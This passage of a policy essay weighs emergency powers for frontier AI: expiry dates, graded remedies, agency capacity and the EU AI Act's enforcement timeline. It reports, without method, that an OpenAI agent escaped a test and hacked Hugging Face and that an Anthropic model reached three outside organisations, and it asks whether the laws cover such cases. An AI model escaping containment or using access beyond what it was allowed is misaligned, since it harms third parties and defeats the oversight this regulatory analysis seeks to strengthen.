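An expiry date would prevent a future agency from stretching a forgotten AI law to cover a technology Congress never considered. It would also make Congress review how officials had used the power and whether they had needed it. Congress reviewed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power in this way in 2010, but only after a financial crisis. Rasser would require Congress to reauthorise his proposed agency periodically, after a review by government auditors.

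If the power has an expiry date, Congress might let it lapse through ordinary delay just when officials need it. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the date at least five years ahead and letting any order already in force run its full term. Neither House bill includes an expiry date, so their sponsors apparently worry more about losing the power than about keeping it too long.

### Graded remedies and the people to apply them

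Rasser proposes a ladder of responses that depend on how serious a problem is.

- For a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer would repair the flaw and watch for attacks.
- If a model gave moderate help to people who wanted to misuse it, the developer would limit access and keep better records of use.
- If a highly dangerous ability had safeguards that people could bypass, the government would restrict the model temporarily until the developer fixed them.
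- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

Amazon's finding would have ranked lowest on this scale if Anthropic described it accurately. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar distinctions, because an order could apply only to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model. But the act wouldn't require the secretary to try the mildest effective measure first.

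Rasser would give his agency 72 hours to check an urgent claim and issue a temporary order, then 30 days to write a full decision. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. He expects 72 hours to be enough because the agency would have tested the model before release and would only need to check one claim against those results.

Leaving a power completely unused creates a serious problem, because officials who have never examined a company's models can't judge a warning about them in three days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but by Rasser's account it had only about 30 staff and had received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

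Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money to build such expertise early. They favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. They also think reporting duties require little work, estimating that the Biden administration's proposed rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock would put off heavy regulation until the need is clear, while Rasser wants a mandatory 30-day review before every frontier release. He argues that the review would mostly run alongside tests developers already do. It would give officials better information, but it would also involve the government in every release, so his emergency power would not really be a reserve power. Regular reports and voluntary testing seem enough at first, provided officials can demand access to a model as soon as they receive a credible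 warning.

### The European Union's delayed powers

The European Union has tried a version of a reserve power that took effect on a set date. Its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

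Developers therefore had a year to comply before they faced fines, and knew when that year would end. This avoided much of the uncertainty that arises when an American agency claims authority but doesn't use it. But the date didn't depend on how dangerous AI was. In mid-July 2026, about two weeks before the powers took effect, an OpenAI agent escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations that summer.

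The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. It then sent the companies formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that in December the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

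*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models still used only for research or prototyping. OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal evaluation and relied partly on an unreleased model, so OpenAI can argue that the whole episode was exempt. It could also object to a fine for anything it did before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect.

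The Commission could answer that the duties for the most powerful models include managing risks that arise from their development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It could also argue that the escape counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover, because Hugging Face's systems were real. That argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as something a developer arranges to collect data, which doesn't describe an escape.

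The Commission could also concentrate on models already on sale. OpenAI's agent relied partly on one of the company's GPT models, and a failure to contain the agent may be evidence of poor security for the models that Europeans use. That gives the Commission a fairly good case for demanding information and examining the companies' security. It would find it harder to fine OpenAI for what an unreleased model did during a test.

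The Act's definitions may cause further trouble. Winter and Bullock point out that the Act regulates models, not the companies that make them, and that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer that changes its models every few weeks could therefore dispute which of them was on the market when an incident occurred. The Commission can update some of the Act's technical details, but not the basic choice to regulate models.

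The AI Kill Switch Act has almost the same gap as the European law. Its definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so DHS might have had no power over the Hugging Face attack, which Roll Call mentioned in its first sentence on the bill. DHS could argue that the attack still counts, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment and OpenAI's agent had left it. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this dispute because its emergency power expressly covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release.
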